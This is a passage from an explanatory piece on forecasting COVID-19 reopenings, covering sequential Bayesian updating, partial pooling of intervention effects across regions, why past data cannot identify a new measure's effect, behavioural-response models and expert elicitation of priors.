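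The CoMix model did best over Christmas 2020 and the third lockdown, when contacts were low and steady. The easing of that lockdown is more relevant to a reopening. During that period, the CoMix model forecast infections two or more weeks ahead better than the other three models, but assuming no change did better still. The CoMix model's case forecasts were worse than those of the model without links between age groups.

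One reason is that the team kept contacts at their level on the forecast date, so the model could use increases in contact that the survey had already recorded but could not anticipate further increases the next week. The forecast intervals were also too narrow. Even in the best case, infections one week ahead with CoMix, fewer than 75 per cent of outcomes fell within the 90 per cent intervals. The test was also favourable, because the team used final data that forecasters would not have had at the time.

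### Updating without starting again

A forecaster who uses MCMC normally has to fit the model to the whole series again whenever new data arrive. Sequential Monte Carlo can instead carry the posterior forward, using Bayes' theorem in this form:

    p(θ | data to week t+1) ∝ p(new data | θ, data to week t) × p(θ | data to week t)

Each week's posterior becomes the next week's prior, so the forecaster does not need to recalculate the likelihood of any earlier week. In the earlier example with 110 hospital admissions, the probabilities of an R of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 were 0.3, 65.2 and 34.5 per cent. If 130 people are admitted the following week, the Poisson probability of that count is practically zero for an R of 0.8, 0.0063 for 1.0 and 0.0344 for 1.2. Multiplying these values by the previous probabilities and rescaling gives 26 per cent for an R of 1.0 and 74 per cent for 1.2.

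A real model has too many combinations of parameter values to list, so the algorithm keeps several hundred of them and updates their weights. It must also estimate the hidden infections, so each combination has its own particle filter with hundreds of simulated epidemics. This nested method is called SMC² (sequential Monte Carlo squared).

After several updates, a few parameter sets hold most of the weight. SMC² then copies them and uses MCMC steps to spread the copies out. These steps reprocess all the data so far, so the algorithm avoids a full refit at most updates but not all.

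Norway used a sequential method for its regional forecasts during the pandemic. In *A real-time regional model for COVID-19*, Engebretsen, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues (2023) describe a version that needs no likelihood formula. It keeps the parameter values whose simulated epidemics resemble the observed admissions and positive tests. R can change at set dates, including the March 2020 lockdown and the national reopening of kindergartens on 20 April. The team reported that forecasts up to three weeks ahead were precise and well calibrated. Because R takes a new value after each change, researchers can estimate the effect of a reopening quickly, but only from data collected after it.

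### Four age groups in Ireland

Adding age groups makes particle filters much less efficient. Suppose one simulated epidemic in ten matches this week's cases in any one age group. If the matches are independent, one in 10,000 will match all four groups, so a filter with a few hundred simulations will probably contain none that do.

Temfack and Wyse used a block particle filter to deal with this. It simulates all the age groups together, so they still infect each other, but selects the best simulations for each group separately and then recombines them. A simulation that fits the data for young people but not for older people can therefore still contribute its results for young people. Recombining weakens the statistical links between groups, so the posterior is approximate.

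The method was applied to daily cases in Ireland from 1 March to 17 July 2022, after the country had relaxed its restrictions. The period covers the end of one Omicron wave and the rise of another. The model keeps the contact matrix fixed and lets each age group's susceptibility vary over time, so any change in contacts or immunity appears as a change in susceptibility.

| Age group | Estimated susceptibility | Contribution to transmission |
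|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | Lowest throughout | Highest in early March; above 1 again from May |
| 25–44 | Intermediate | Largest sustained contribution; highest in summer |
| 45–64 | Intermediate | Just above 1 for a short time around early June |
| 65 and over | Highest for most of the period | Never above about 0.61 |

An age group's contribution to R is the number of people of any age one infectious person in the group is expected to infect. Older people were the most likely to catch the disease from a given contact, but they had too few contacts to pass it on widely. Overall, R fell to about 0.75 in early April and peaked at about 1.15 in early June.

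The finding about contributions is firmer than the one about susceptibility. When Temfack and Wyse changed the weights of school, work and community contacts by 30 per cent, one at a time, the estimates of susceptibility shifted by up to about 20 per cent and those of contributions by at most about 9 per cent. Ireland also stopped testing everyone with symptoms during the period and focused on people at higher risk, which could have made older people look more susceptible than they were.

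The study estimates transmission and does not test a reopening forecast. Temfack and Wyse made one 14-day forecast, from 17 July, with susceptibility fixed at its latest value. The forecast was slightly too high, probably because susceptibility was still falling. The 95 per cent intervals contained 13 of the 14 daily counts for people aged 25 to 44, but only 11 for each of the two oldest groups. Temfack and Wyse called the forecast conditional, meaning it would not hold if transmission conditions changed. The whole analysis took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores, which is fast enough for weekly forecasts.

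### Learning from the lockdown and from other places

Forecasters can also learn about a reopening before it happens, for example from the lockdown itself. In the invented population with separate home, work and school contacts, R was 2.94 with everything open and 0.66 with home contacts only. If nothing else changes, the steps of reopening must together multiply R by 4.5. If forecasters then see R double to 1.32 when schools half-open, they know the remaining steps can multiply it by only another 2.2.

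This limits the total but does not determine how much each remaining step contributes. The total may also be smaller, because people do not necessarily go back to normal when the rules allow it, as Gimma and colleagues found among English adults. A more transmissible variant would raise R, possibly above its original level.

The other source is places that have already tried the same step. A modeller could estimate its effect separately in each region, but early estimates are noisy. Assuming the same effect everywhere reduces the noise but ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which each region has its own effect and all the effects come from a common distribution. In a simple version of the model that Bhatt and colleagues describe:

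    log R_m(t) = log R_m(0) + Σ_k δ_km × x_km(t)
    δ_km ~ Normal(μ_k, τ_k²)

R_m(0) is the starting value of R in region m, and x_km(t) is 1 when change k is in force there and 0 otherwise. δ_km is the effect of that change on log R in the region. The average effect across regions is μ_k, and τ_k measures how much the effect varies between regions. The model estimates μ_k and τ_k from all the regions together.

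Suppose reopening schools multiplied R by 1.5 on average in ten regions. On the log scale, the effect varied between regions with a standard deviation τ of 0.15, and the average had a standard error of 0.05. For a region that has not yet reopened its schools, the forecast is also 1.5, with a 95 per cent range of 1.1 to 2.0. Assuming the same effect everywhere would give a range of 1.4 to 1.7, which is too narrow because it leaves out the differences between regions.

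Suppose the region reopens, and data from its first weeks give an estimated multiplier of only 1.1, with a large standard error of 0.3 on the log scale. Partial pooling combines this estimate with the average from the other regions and gives 1.4. As the region's data accumulate, its own estimate gets more weight relative to that average.

### Intervention effects in 11 European countries

The best-known application is to the lockdowns of spring 2020. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) fitted one model to deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May. They assumed that R changed only on days when a government introduced a measure, and that most measures had the same proportional effect in every country. The exception was the last measure in each country, usually a lockdown, whose effect they partially pooled across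 countries.

Average R fell by 82 per cent, from 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 at the end of the period. Flaxman and colleagues attributed most of this fall to lockdown, which they estimated cut R by 81 per cent (95 per cent interval 75 to 87). They could not separate the effects of the other measures, such as school closures and bans on public events, because governments had introduced them within days of each other. Their approach uses evidence from countries with older epidemics to improve estimates for countries where deaths have not yet had time to respond to the measures.

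The main published criticism concerns the special treatment of the last measure. Sweden had no lockdown, and its last measure in the model was a ban on public events. Critics reran the original code and found that this ban appeared to cut R by 71 per cent in Sweden, but by less than 2 per cent on average in the other ten countries. When they counted a different Swedish measure as the last, the large effect moved to that measure.

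R may have fallen steeply everywhere within a few weeks, with the model's structure assigning most of the fall to whichever intervention came last. This is more plausible than the same kind of ban being nearly as effective as a lockdown in one country and almost useless in ten others. The interval of 75 to 87 per cent excludes this uncertainty because it assumes that the structure is right.

Bhatt and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later added mobility data to the analysis and still found that lockdown had the largest effect. This only partly answers the objection, because they used the same countries, measures and death data, and the measures were introduced close together.

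The criticism therefore seriously weakens the estimate for lockdown alone. The estimate of the combined fall in R is much more secure, because it does not depend on how much of the fall each intervention caused. Flaxman and colleagues also noted that separate studies of France and Germany, using hospital records and reported cases, had found similar values of R. The combined estimate still includes the effect of any voluntary changes in behaviour.

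The combined figure implies that a complete return to the conditions of early March 2020 would have multiplied R by about 5.8, before accounting for immunity. But a government that plans to open only schools needs to know the effect of schools alone, which these data could not provide.

Separating the effects requires data from places that introduced measures in different orders. *Seasonal variation in SARS-CoV-2 transmission in temperate climates* builds on models of this kind and covers 143 European regions. If one region closes schools before shops and another does the reverse, comparing how R changed in each can show what each measure did. Sudden voluntary changes in behaviour can still distort the estimates if they coincide with the measures.

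Data from more places also show how much effects differ. *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions* covers almost three years in 38 European countries and finds that the effectiveness of restrictions varied substantially between them. Effects also differed within Norway, where Engebretsen and colleagues estimated that lockdown cut R by 85 per cent nationally, with a stronger effect in the most populated counties. Large differences between places mean a large τ, which widens the forecast range for any place that has not yet tried a measure. If no place has tried the measure, the data provide no estimate of μ to carry over.

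## Why past data alone cannot predict a wholly new intervention

A novel intervention is a measure whose effect on contacts does not appear in the data behind the forecast. Suppose a government plans to let people into shops on alternate days according to their date of birth, which nobody has tried before. A modeller can fit a model to a year of deaths by age and learn a good deal about past lockdowns and the number of people now infectious. But the forecast also needs the factor by which the new rule will multiply contacts in shops.

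### The argument

Let a be the contact factor under the new measure. Let θ stand for everything else in the model, including the factors under past measures and the present state of the epidemic. The argument has two premises:

1. The forecast depends on a. With the same θ, different values of a lead to different numbers of infections once the measure starts.
2. The likelihood of the past data does not contain a. Nobody had lived under the measure when those people fell ill, so p(data | θ, a) = p(data | θ).

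Bayes' theorem then gives, for any value of θ:

    p(a | θ, data) = p(data | θ) × p(a | θ) / p(data | θ) = p(a | θ)

If the likelihood of the past data does not depend on a, the effect of the new intervention, it cancels, and the posterior for a, given the other parameters θ, equals the prior. If the prior also treats a as independent of θ, then p(a | data) = p(a), however long the inference window. The likelihood can depend slightly on a if people react to the announcement of a measure before it starts, for instance by stocking up. Otherwise it does not depend on a, whichever method the modeller uses to compute it.

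Statisticians call a parameter unidentified if the data are equally probable whatever its value. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state the general result that once the identified parameters are known, data do not revise the prior for an unidentified one. They also recall the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that this causes a Bayesian no real difficulty, because a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior. That is true, but it can mislead forecasters, because the software will produce a median and an interval for any measure without showing that the part about the new contacts came entirely from the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) repeats a warning associated with Poirier that "there is no Bayesian free lunch", meaning that such a model can be analysed, but the data provide no information about certain parameters.

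Li and colleagues wrote that expert judgement determines weakly identifiable parameters through the prior. Until a new measure begins, expert judgement entirely determines its contact factor in this way.

The data can still indirectly change the estimate of a if the prior links a to something in θ. Suppose a government has reopened primary schools and plans to reopen secondary schools. Before seeing any data, the modeller expects a contact factor of 0.5 for each, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two factors. The primary-school factor then turns out to be exactly 0.8. The expected factor for secondary schools rises to 0.74, and its standard deviation falls to 0.12.

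The modeller has learned about secondary schools only through their assumed correlation with primary schools, which no amount of primary-school data can test. If the correlation had been zero, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5. More primary-school data also cannot reduce the standard deviation below 0.12, because the primary factor is already known exactly. Partial pooling across regions relies on a similar assumption, that a new region resembles the others.

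Modellers often give a second lockdown the same factor as the first, without noticing that this assumes the two factors are perfectly correlated. The data then appear to determine the new factor precisely. Florens and Simoni show that in models with a fixed number of parameters, only a prior of this extreme kind makes an unidentified parameter identified, and they call the result completely artificial.

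### Two populations with the same past

The invented population of young people and adults makes the problem concrete. Suppose a second modeller agrees with the first about total contacts and home contacts, but divides the rest between settings differently. Instead of 12 school contacts and 3 other contacts with each other, young people have 6 and 9:

    School = [ 6  0 ]        Other = [ 9  6 ]
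             [ 0  0 ]                [ 2  3 ]

Home and work contacts are as before, and so is the sum of all four matrices. If the data cover a period with everything open and a lockdown with home contacts only, the two versions predict exactly the same infections in every age group on every day. They part only when schools open at half, where the second version gives:

    C = [ 6  3 ]        trace = 9,  determinant = 15,  eigenvalue = 6.79
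        [ 1  3 ]        R = 0.14 × 6.79 = 0.95

| | 12 school contacts | 6 school contacts |
|---|---|---|
| R with everything open | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| R with home contacts only | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| R with home contacts and schools at half | 1.32 | 0.95 |

A forecaster who starts out thinking the two versions are equally likely will still think so after fitting all the data, so the forecast gives equal chances of a growing and a shrinking epidemic. Once the age mix has settled, infections grow more than ninefold over eight generations in one version and fall by a third in the other, so an average R of 1.14 would not describe either version.

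The odds start to change when schools open. Suppose the last generation before the reopening had 100 infections. The next generation should have about 97 if young people have 12 school contacts, and 82 if they have 6. If the forecaster could count every infection and found 97, the odds would move to about 80:20 in favor of 12 contacts. Counts by age would help more, because the two predictions differ only in infections among the young, with 55 expected for 12 contacts and 40 for 6. Finding 55 infected young people and 42 infected adults would move the odds to about 93:7. Real data arrive late and miss many infections, so the odds would move more slowly.

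Even then, we can estimate only the product of the school factor and the number of school contacts from the data. Suppose R settles at 0.95. Young people could normally have 6 school contacts, with half of them back, or 12, with only a quarter back because schools are keeping pupils apart. If schools then open fully, R rises to 1.32 in the first case and 2.13 in the second. A successful partial reopening may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when schools open further.

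Other evidence could have separated the two versions before any reopening. A contact diary would have helped because it records where people met. A school holiday before the lockdown would also have helped, since it would have lowered R from 2.94 to 2.10 if young people had 12 school contacts, but only to 2.41 if they had 6. The missing knowledge is therefore sometimes available outside the series of deaths, but no diary or holiday can provide it for a rule that nobody has lived under.

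### Limits on R without a prior for the new factor

A forecaster with no view about the new factor can still rule out some outcomes. If a reopening restores some of the lost contacts and changes nothing else, every entry in the contact matrix lies between its lockdown value and its normal value. The matrix's largest eigenvalue never falls when an entry rises, so R must lie between its lockdown value of 0.66 and its normal value of 2.94, however the restored contacts are split between settings.

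Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit a parameter to a range without determining its value. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on that range, according to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012). The data determine the ends of the range, but the relative probability of the values inside it still depends on the prior. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) uses the term "indirect learning" for the same effect, in which evidence about one parameter narrows the possible values of another.

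A range from 0.66 to 2.94 is too wide to guide most decisions, but a few safe assumptions can narrow it. Reopening schools mainly restores contacts among the young, which the lockdown had cut by 15 a day.

| Assumption about the reopening | Range for R |
|---|---|
| It restores some of the lost contacts | 0.66–2.94 |
| It restores only contacts among young people | 0.66–2.55 |
| It restores at most half of those | 0.66–1.52 |

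The limits on R are enough to tell whether the epidemic would grow or shrink when both are on the same side of 1. If 70 per cent of each age group were immune, R would be between 0.20 and 0.88, and the epidemic would shrink under any reopening. If R were already above 1 in lockdown, the epidemic would grow under any reopening. Governments usually consider reopening when one limit is below 1 and the other is above it, so the epidemic could either grow or shrink. The upper limit is still useful to a hospital that has to prepare for the worst case.

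The limits on R also depend on conditions that may not hold under a new measure. A more transmissible variant would raise the upper limit, as would a rule that raises some contacts above normal levels, such as letting pairs of households merge. Masks could take R below its lockdown value by making the remaining contacts less risky.

### Degrees of novelty

Few reopenings are entirely new or entirely familiar.

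| Planned change | What past data provide | What the forecaster must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a known measure | Contacts before and during the measure | How far people return to old habits |
| Recombining known parts | The effect of each part in other combinations | That each part works as it did before |
| Moving a measure to a new place | Its effect elsewhere, and how much that varied | That the new place resembles the others |
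| A measure tried nowhere | Nothing about its contact factor | The factor itself |

Even the reversal of an earlier intervention, which seems the safest case to predict, is predictable only if people return to their earlier behaviour. English adults did not do so when the first lockdown eased.

Closing schools while people over 70 stay at home is a recombination of lockdown measures. Adhikari and colleagues thought that data from before and during a lockdown would be enough to predict it. The two versions of the invented population show that the data must also separate the effects of the individual measures, which they don't if the lockdown closes everything on the same day. The projection for English schools in March 2021 had a better basis, because it compared a lockdown in which schools were open with one in which they were closed.

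A measure can also be familiar while its effect remains unknown. The study of 11 European countries could not isolate the effect of school closures, so a forecaster in May 2020 had less evidence than it seemed about what reopening only the schools would do. Whether any place has tried a measure separately from other measures matters more than how many places have tried it.

PyRoss has one factor for all workplaces, so reopening factories and reopening restaurants are the same intervention in the model. Adhikari and colleagues suggested dividing workplaces by occupation or sector and adding separate matrices for shops, catering and entertainment, which they expected to improve predictions. This would let modellers describe more new rules in terms of known contacts. But it would also add factors that they could not estimate separately from a series of deaths, so they would need extra data,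 such as diaries that record the type of workplace.

### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this problem long before epidemic modellers did. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight argued that change does not in itself prevent prediction. If all changes followed known, unvarying laws, people could foresee them indefinitely far ahead, but knowledge of the future is imperfect. Knight also called it a paradox that the problem of knowledge exists only because the future differs from the past, yet solving it "depends on the future being like the past". UncertaintyBlog's *Frank Knight’s spin on Hume’s induction paradox* interprets this as an extension of David Hume's question of why we should expect the sun to rise tomorrow.

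Jacob Marschak made the point more practical in a 1953 essay, *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*. His example was a firm that pays a tax on its sales. If the tax rate has often changed, the firm can learn from its own records how the rate affects its profits. If the rate is about to change for the first time, those records are not enough, and the firm needs to know how its customers respond to prices and how its costs depend on output. A forecaster therefore has to understand more when the planned change has not happened before.

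In the 1970s, many economists used models fitted to past data to compare policies that no government had yet followed. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations could in principle provide no useful information about the actual consequences. He wrote the models in this form:

    y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, shock)

Here y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, and θ is a set of parameters, treated as fixed, that describe how people behave. The standard method was to estimate θ from past data, insert a new policy for x and run the model forward. Lucas objected that θ comes from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change θ.

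In one of his examples, people spend 90 per cent of any lasting rise in income and nothing out of a temporary one. If half of the past variation in income was lasting, an economist will find that people spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. Suppose the government then adopts a policy that makes 90 per cent of the variation lasting. The estimate of 45 cents was correct under the old policy, but people will now spend 81 cents of each extra dollar, even though they follow the same rule as before.

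If people expect a reopening to last only a month, they may hurry to see everyone they have missed. A contact factor estimated from that month could then be wrong for a permanent reopening, when people may take their time. The earlier argument assumed that only the new factor was missing and that the rest of θ carried over. If Lucas is right, parameters that the data did identify may also change on the day of the reopening. Biological parameters, such as the time from infection to symptoms, should stay the same, but those that partly reflect behaviour may not. In an epidemic model fitted to deaths, one of these is β, which captures the effect of anything that makes a contact more or less risky.

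Lucas also explained why accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the results of a new policy. Economic forecasters regularly adjusted their models to correct recent errors, which kept short-term forecasts accurate while the parameters drifted. The drift did little harm over short periods because people mostly adapt slowly. Similarly, if a modeller refits an epidemic model every week, its accurate forecasts of deaths for three weeks at a time are no evidence that it can predict the results of a new intervention.

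A common reply is that new policies usually consist of familiar components. For example, forecasters can use past price changes to predict how a new tax will affect sales if customers treat the tax like any other price rise. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts progress on forecasting the effects of policies never tried before among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics. The method is to find quantities that stay the same under the new policy and predict from those.

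Epidemic modellers can partly predict a new intervention from contacts that have already been measured, as they do when they model a reopening from home, work and school contacts. If contact diaries record how many people meet in restaurants, a modeller can remove those contacts even if the government has never closed restaurants before. The prediction holds if the diners stay at home, but if they invite the same friends round instead, closing restaurants may have no effect on transmission, or even increase it. The diaries don't record what people would do if restaurants closed, so part of the forecast still rests on judgement. That part is small when a rule removes contacts that people cannot easily replace, such as those in a classroom, and large when it restricts one of several ways to meet.

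### People respond to risk as well as rules

People also change their behaviour when the rules stay the same. Alessandro Vespignani, a modeller at Northeastern University, told the university's news service that opening umbrellas does not affect the rain, but an epidemic spreads differently if everyone becomes more careful.

Behavioural responses can have a large effect on case numbers. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* (2015) uses television audiences as a proxy for time spent at home. Removing the behavioural response from the fitted model more than quadrupled projected cases by day 41, while doubling the response halved them.

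The effect of a reopening is hard to predict because it is difficult to separate compliance with government orders from voluntary caution. Suppose a lockdown has reduced contacts to 30 per cent of normal. Orders may have multiplied contacts by 0.5 and caution by 0.6, or orders by 0.75 and caution by 0.4. Both combinations give 0.30, so both fit the past data. If the government lifts its orders and people stay as cautious as before, contacts return to 60 per cent of normal in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. If R is proportional to contacts and is 2.94 in normal times, it would be 1.76 in the first case and 1.18 in the second.

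#### Models with and without a behavioural response

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, compared both kinds of model on deaths from COVID-19 in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. The baseline was an SEIR model with deaths and a constant transmission rate. In the others, transmission fell as deaths rose. The simplest form was:

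    β(t) = β₀ × exp(−ζ × daily deaths)

β here combines the contact rate with the risk per contact, and ζ measures how strongly people respond. If ζ is 0, the model becomes the baseline. Another version, the mixed form, also divides by 1 + ζ × daily deaths, so transmission falls faster. The table gives results for the mixed form in six of the 20 places. The error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared observed deaths, and a Bayes factor above 1 favours the behavioural model.

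| Place | Error, constant transmission | Error, behavioural response | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 0.029 | 0.013 | 11,551 |
| Indiana | 0.090 | 0.009 | 126 |
| Massachusetts | 0.038 | 0.014 | 23 |
| New Jersey | 0.043 | 0.015 | 3.7 |
| Iowa | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.51 |
| New York | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.02 |

The behavioural model fitted better than the baseline model in all 20 places except Iowa and New York. It could reproduce a steep rise in deaths followed by a slow decline, while in the baseline model deaths fell too quickly after the peak.

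These scores measure how well each model fits data it has already used, not how well it forecasts. The baseline was also easy to improve on because it held transmission constant, which ignores both voluntary behaviour change and the stay-at-home orders many states issued during these months. The behavioural models could match the effect of the orders by treating it as a response to deaths. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that transmission changed, but it only weakly indicates how much of the change was voluntary.

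The baseline model gave a lower estimate of the initial reproduction number (R), before anyone had changed their behaviour, in all 20 places, by a median of 1.26. Pant and colleagues found the same bias in simulated epidemics where they knew the true value. A model with constant transmission has to fit both the fast early growth and the later slowdown with a single rate, so that rate is too low for the start. A forecaster who took the upper limit for R from such a model would underestimate the worst case for a full reopening.

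#### Forecasts from behavioural models

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, tested forecasts from three models. They fitted the models to weekly deaths in the first wave in eight cities, including London, New York and Jakarta, and in the South African province of Gauteng. Each week they forecast deaths for the next four weeks. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The table shows each score divided by that of a simple forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level; lower is better.

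| How behaviour enters the model | Median relative score | Forecasts that beat the simple one |
|---|---|---|
| Some people become cautious as deaths rise, and later relax | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Google mobility data set the level of contacts | 0.67 | 60% |
| Transmission falls directly as deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

All three models also consistently beat two growth curves that include neither behaviour nor transmission. The best model overall used no behavioural data, but its lead over the mobility model was small and the ranking varied between places. The mobility model had the best median in six of the nine places.

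The mobility model also assumes that contacts will stay the same throughout the forecast, which is reasonable in an ordinary week but wrong when the rules change, as in a reopening. Gozzi and colleagues had no future mobility data, so they kept contacts at their latest level throughout each forecast. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (2025) likewise fixes mobility and indoor contacts at their latest known values.

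In the model with cautious people, behaviour changes during the forecast because people relax as deaths fall. But none of the three models distinguishes voluntary changes from those that governments ordered. The rate at which people relax is therefore estimated from a period when rules also restricted them, and lifting the rules could change that rate.

Santiago de Chile is a real counterpart to the two invented populations. Two models fitted the deaths there about equally well, but the basic reproduction number was 4.20 in the mobility model and 1.87 in the model with cautious people. A criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters gave the mobility model a 64 per cent chance of being the best of the three models and the model with cautious people a 36 per cent chance. If everyone in the city had gone back to normal while immunity was low, the mobility model would have predicted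 more than twice as much transmission as the other.

A behavioural response also changes the forecast for a reopening. Suppose schools open at half and R would be 1.32 without any caution. Under the exponential form used by Pant and colleagues, growth stops when caution has cut transmission by a factor of 1.32. Ignoring delays and immunity, this happens at about 28 deaths a day if ζ is 0.01 and at about 6 if it is 0.05. The epidemic levels off in both cases, while a model without the response would predict growth until immunity slowed it.

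This may be why some transmission models predicted too many deaths. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021) reports substantial overestimates from the Imperial College model and many others, even within the first four weeks of a forecast, and suggests that people and governments reacted to the worsening situation. Modeling this response should reduce the error, but the forecaster then also needs to know ζ under the new rules. An estimate of ζ from a lockdown combines the effects of fear and compliance, and people may respond less to the same number of deaths once the government has told them it is safe to go out.

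## Using expert judgement about contacts as a prior

Past data do not determine the contact factor of a new measure, so the forecast depends on a prior for it. The people who will carry out the measure are an obvious source for this prior, because they know things that data on deaths by age do not contain. For example, a headteacher preparing to reopen a school knows how many pupils fit in each classroom, how many parents may keep their children at home and how well five-year-olds keep their distance. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such judgements into probability distributions.

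### From a question to a distribution

For a planned school reopening, an elicitation could go as follows.

1. Choose a quantity the experts can picture, such as contacts per pupil per day. R is a poor choice because it also depends on susceptibility, immunity and contacts outside school. The modeller can calculate R from the answers.
2. Define the quantity exactly, including what counts as a contact and whether absent pupils count as having none.
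3. Ask each expert for a low value, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is lower, and a high value, with a 5 per cent chance that it is higher. Then ask for a median. Experts who give their best guess first tend to keep the two ends too close to it, as Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, point out.
4. Fit a probability distribution to each expert's values.
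5. Combine the experts' distributions into one prior.
6. Simulate the epidemic with contact factors drawn from this prior, and show the experts what it implies.

The last step catches mistakes. If the prior gives a 20 per cent chance that pupils will have more contacts than before the epidemic, the modeller should ask the experts whether they meant that. The experts should revise their answers only for reasons to do with contacts, not because they expected a different R.

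Experts can also confuse uncertainty with variation. A teacher who says "between 2 and 20 contacts" may mean that shy children have 2 and sociable ones 20, or that the average is somewhere in that range. The contact matrix contains averages, so only the second meaning gives a prior for the contact factor.

### Two experts and one reopening

In the invented population of young people and adults, R is 0.66 with home contacts only, and each young person normally has 12 contacts a day with other young people at school. If schools reopen, R exceeds 1 when the contact factor is above 0.285, or about 3.4 school contacts per pupil per day.

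Expert A sees a 5 per cent chance of fewer than 2.4 contacts and a 5 per cent chance of more than 7.2. Dividing by 12 gives contact factors of 0.2 and 0.6. The modeller fits a lognormal distribution, which excludes negative values:

    median                 = √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.35
    log standard deviation = ln(0.6 / 0.2) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.33

The threshold of 0.285 is 0.59 standard deviations below the median on the log scale, so A's judgement implies a 72 per cent chance that the epidemic will grow. Expert B thinks many parents may keep their children at home and gives a range of 0.05 to 0.6.

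| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% point of the factor, and R | 0.20 (R = 0.88) | 0.05 (R = 0.71) |
| Median, and R | 0.35 (R = 1.09) | 0.17 (R = 0.85) |
| 95% point, and R | 0.60 (R = 1.48) | 0.60 (R = 1.48) |
| Chance that R exceeds 1 | 72% | about 25% |

To give both experts equal weight, the modeller draws the factor from A's distribution in half the simulations and from B's in the other half. The chance of growth is then about 49 per cent, a forecast that follows directly from the prior. Over eight generations once the age mix has settled, infections double at A's median and fall by nearly three-quarters at B's.

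The estimated chance of growth also depends on the shape of the fitted distribution. A normal distribution through the same two points from B would have a median of 0.325 and give a 59 per cent chance of growth instead of 25. The modeller therefore needs to ask B for a median to choose between the two shapes.

### Equal weights, test questions or discussion

The simplest way to combine experts' distributions is to average them with equal weights. According to *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), the weakness of this method is that it treats all experts as equally knowledgeable. Letting experts weight themselves is no better, because men tend to rate their own expertise higher than women do.

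Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, bases the weights on test questions. The modeller knows the answers, or will soon, and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives 5, 50 and 95 per cent points, which divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in these bands. If a share s_k of the answers to N questions falls in band k, then:

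    calibration = P( χ² > 2N × Σ_k s_k × ln(s_k / p_k) ),   p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)
    weight      ∝ calibration × information

The χ² variable has three degrees of freedom, and empty bands add nothing to the sum. Calibration is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Information is higher for narrower ranges, so experts cannot get a large weight just by giving very wide ones. Calibration varies much more between experts than information does, so it largely determines the weights.

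The weights are unstable when experts answer few questions. If an expert answers seven and the four bands contain 0, 4, 2 and 1 of the true answers, the calibration score is 0.53. If one of the four true answers in the second band had instead been above the expert's 95 per cent point, the score would have been 0.18, so a single answer can cut an expert's weight by about two-thirds. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's warning that ten questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

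The Sheffield method, SHELF, relies on discussion. Experts first write down their own judgements, then explain them to each other with the help of a facilitator. Finally, they agree on one distribution that a reasonable observer might hold after listening to them. If B has heard from parents and A has not, A can take this into account, which no weighting formula allows. However, senior or confident people may dominate the discussion. The review of elicitation methods describes a hybrid, the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss their first estimates and make new ones individually, and a formula then averages the new estimates.

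The choice of method can change the forecast considerably, as A and B show.

| Method | Invented result | Chance that R exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Each expert counts for half | 49% |
| Cooke's weights | A earns four times B's weight | 63% |
| Sheffield method | They agree on a range of 0.1 to 0.6 | 39% |

Evidence that Cooke's weights improve accuracy is mixed. Cooke and Goossens compared them with equal weights, and with the best expert alone, in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens scored the methods with Cooke's own formula, on the same test questions used to set the weights. Such a comparison is almost bound to favour Cooke's weights.

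A fairer test uses new questions, as *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) did with eight simulated experts, 20 test questions and 40 new ones. Weighting the experts by performance, without dropping any, reduced the error to 0.81 to 0.87 times that of equal weights. The more common "optimised" version drops low-scoring experts to maximise the combined score. It put almost all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on the new questions.

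Real experts may be less consistent than simulated ones. In a series of surveys of US infectious-disease modellers in early 2020, McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that performance weights did not significantly improve on equal weights, because the same people did not do well every time. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared the two kinds of weights for forecasts of US cases and deaths. For deaths, performance weights improved the combined computer models and worsened the combined human forecasts when the team filled in missing forecasts with one method, and did the reverse with another.

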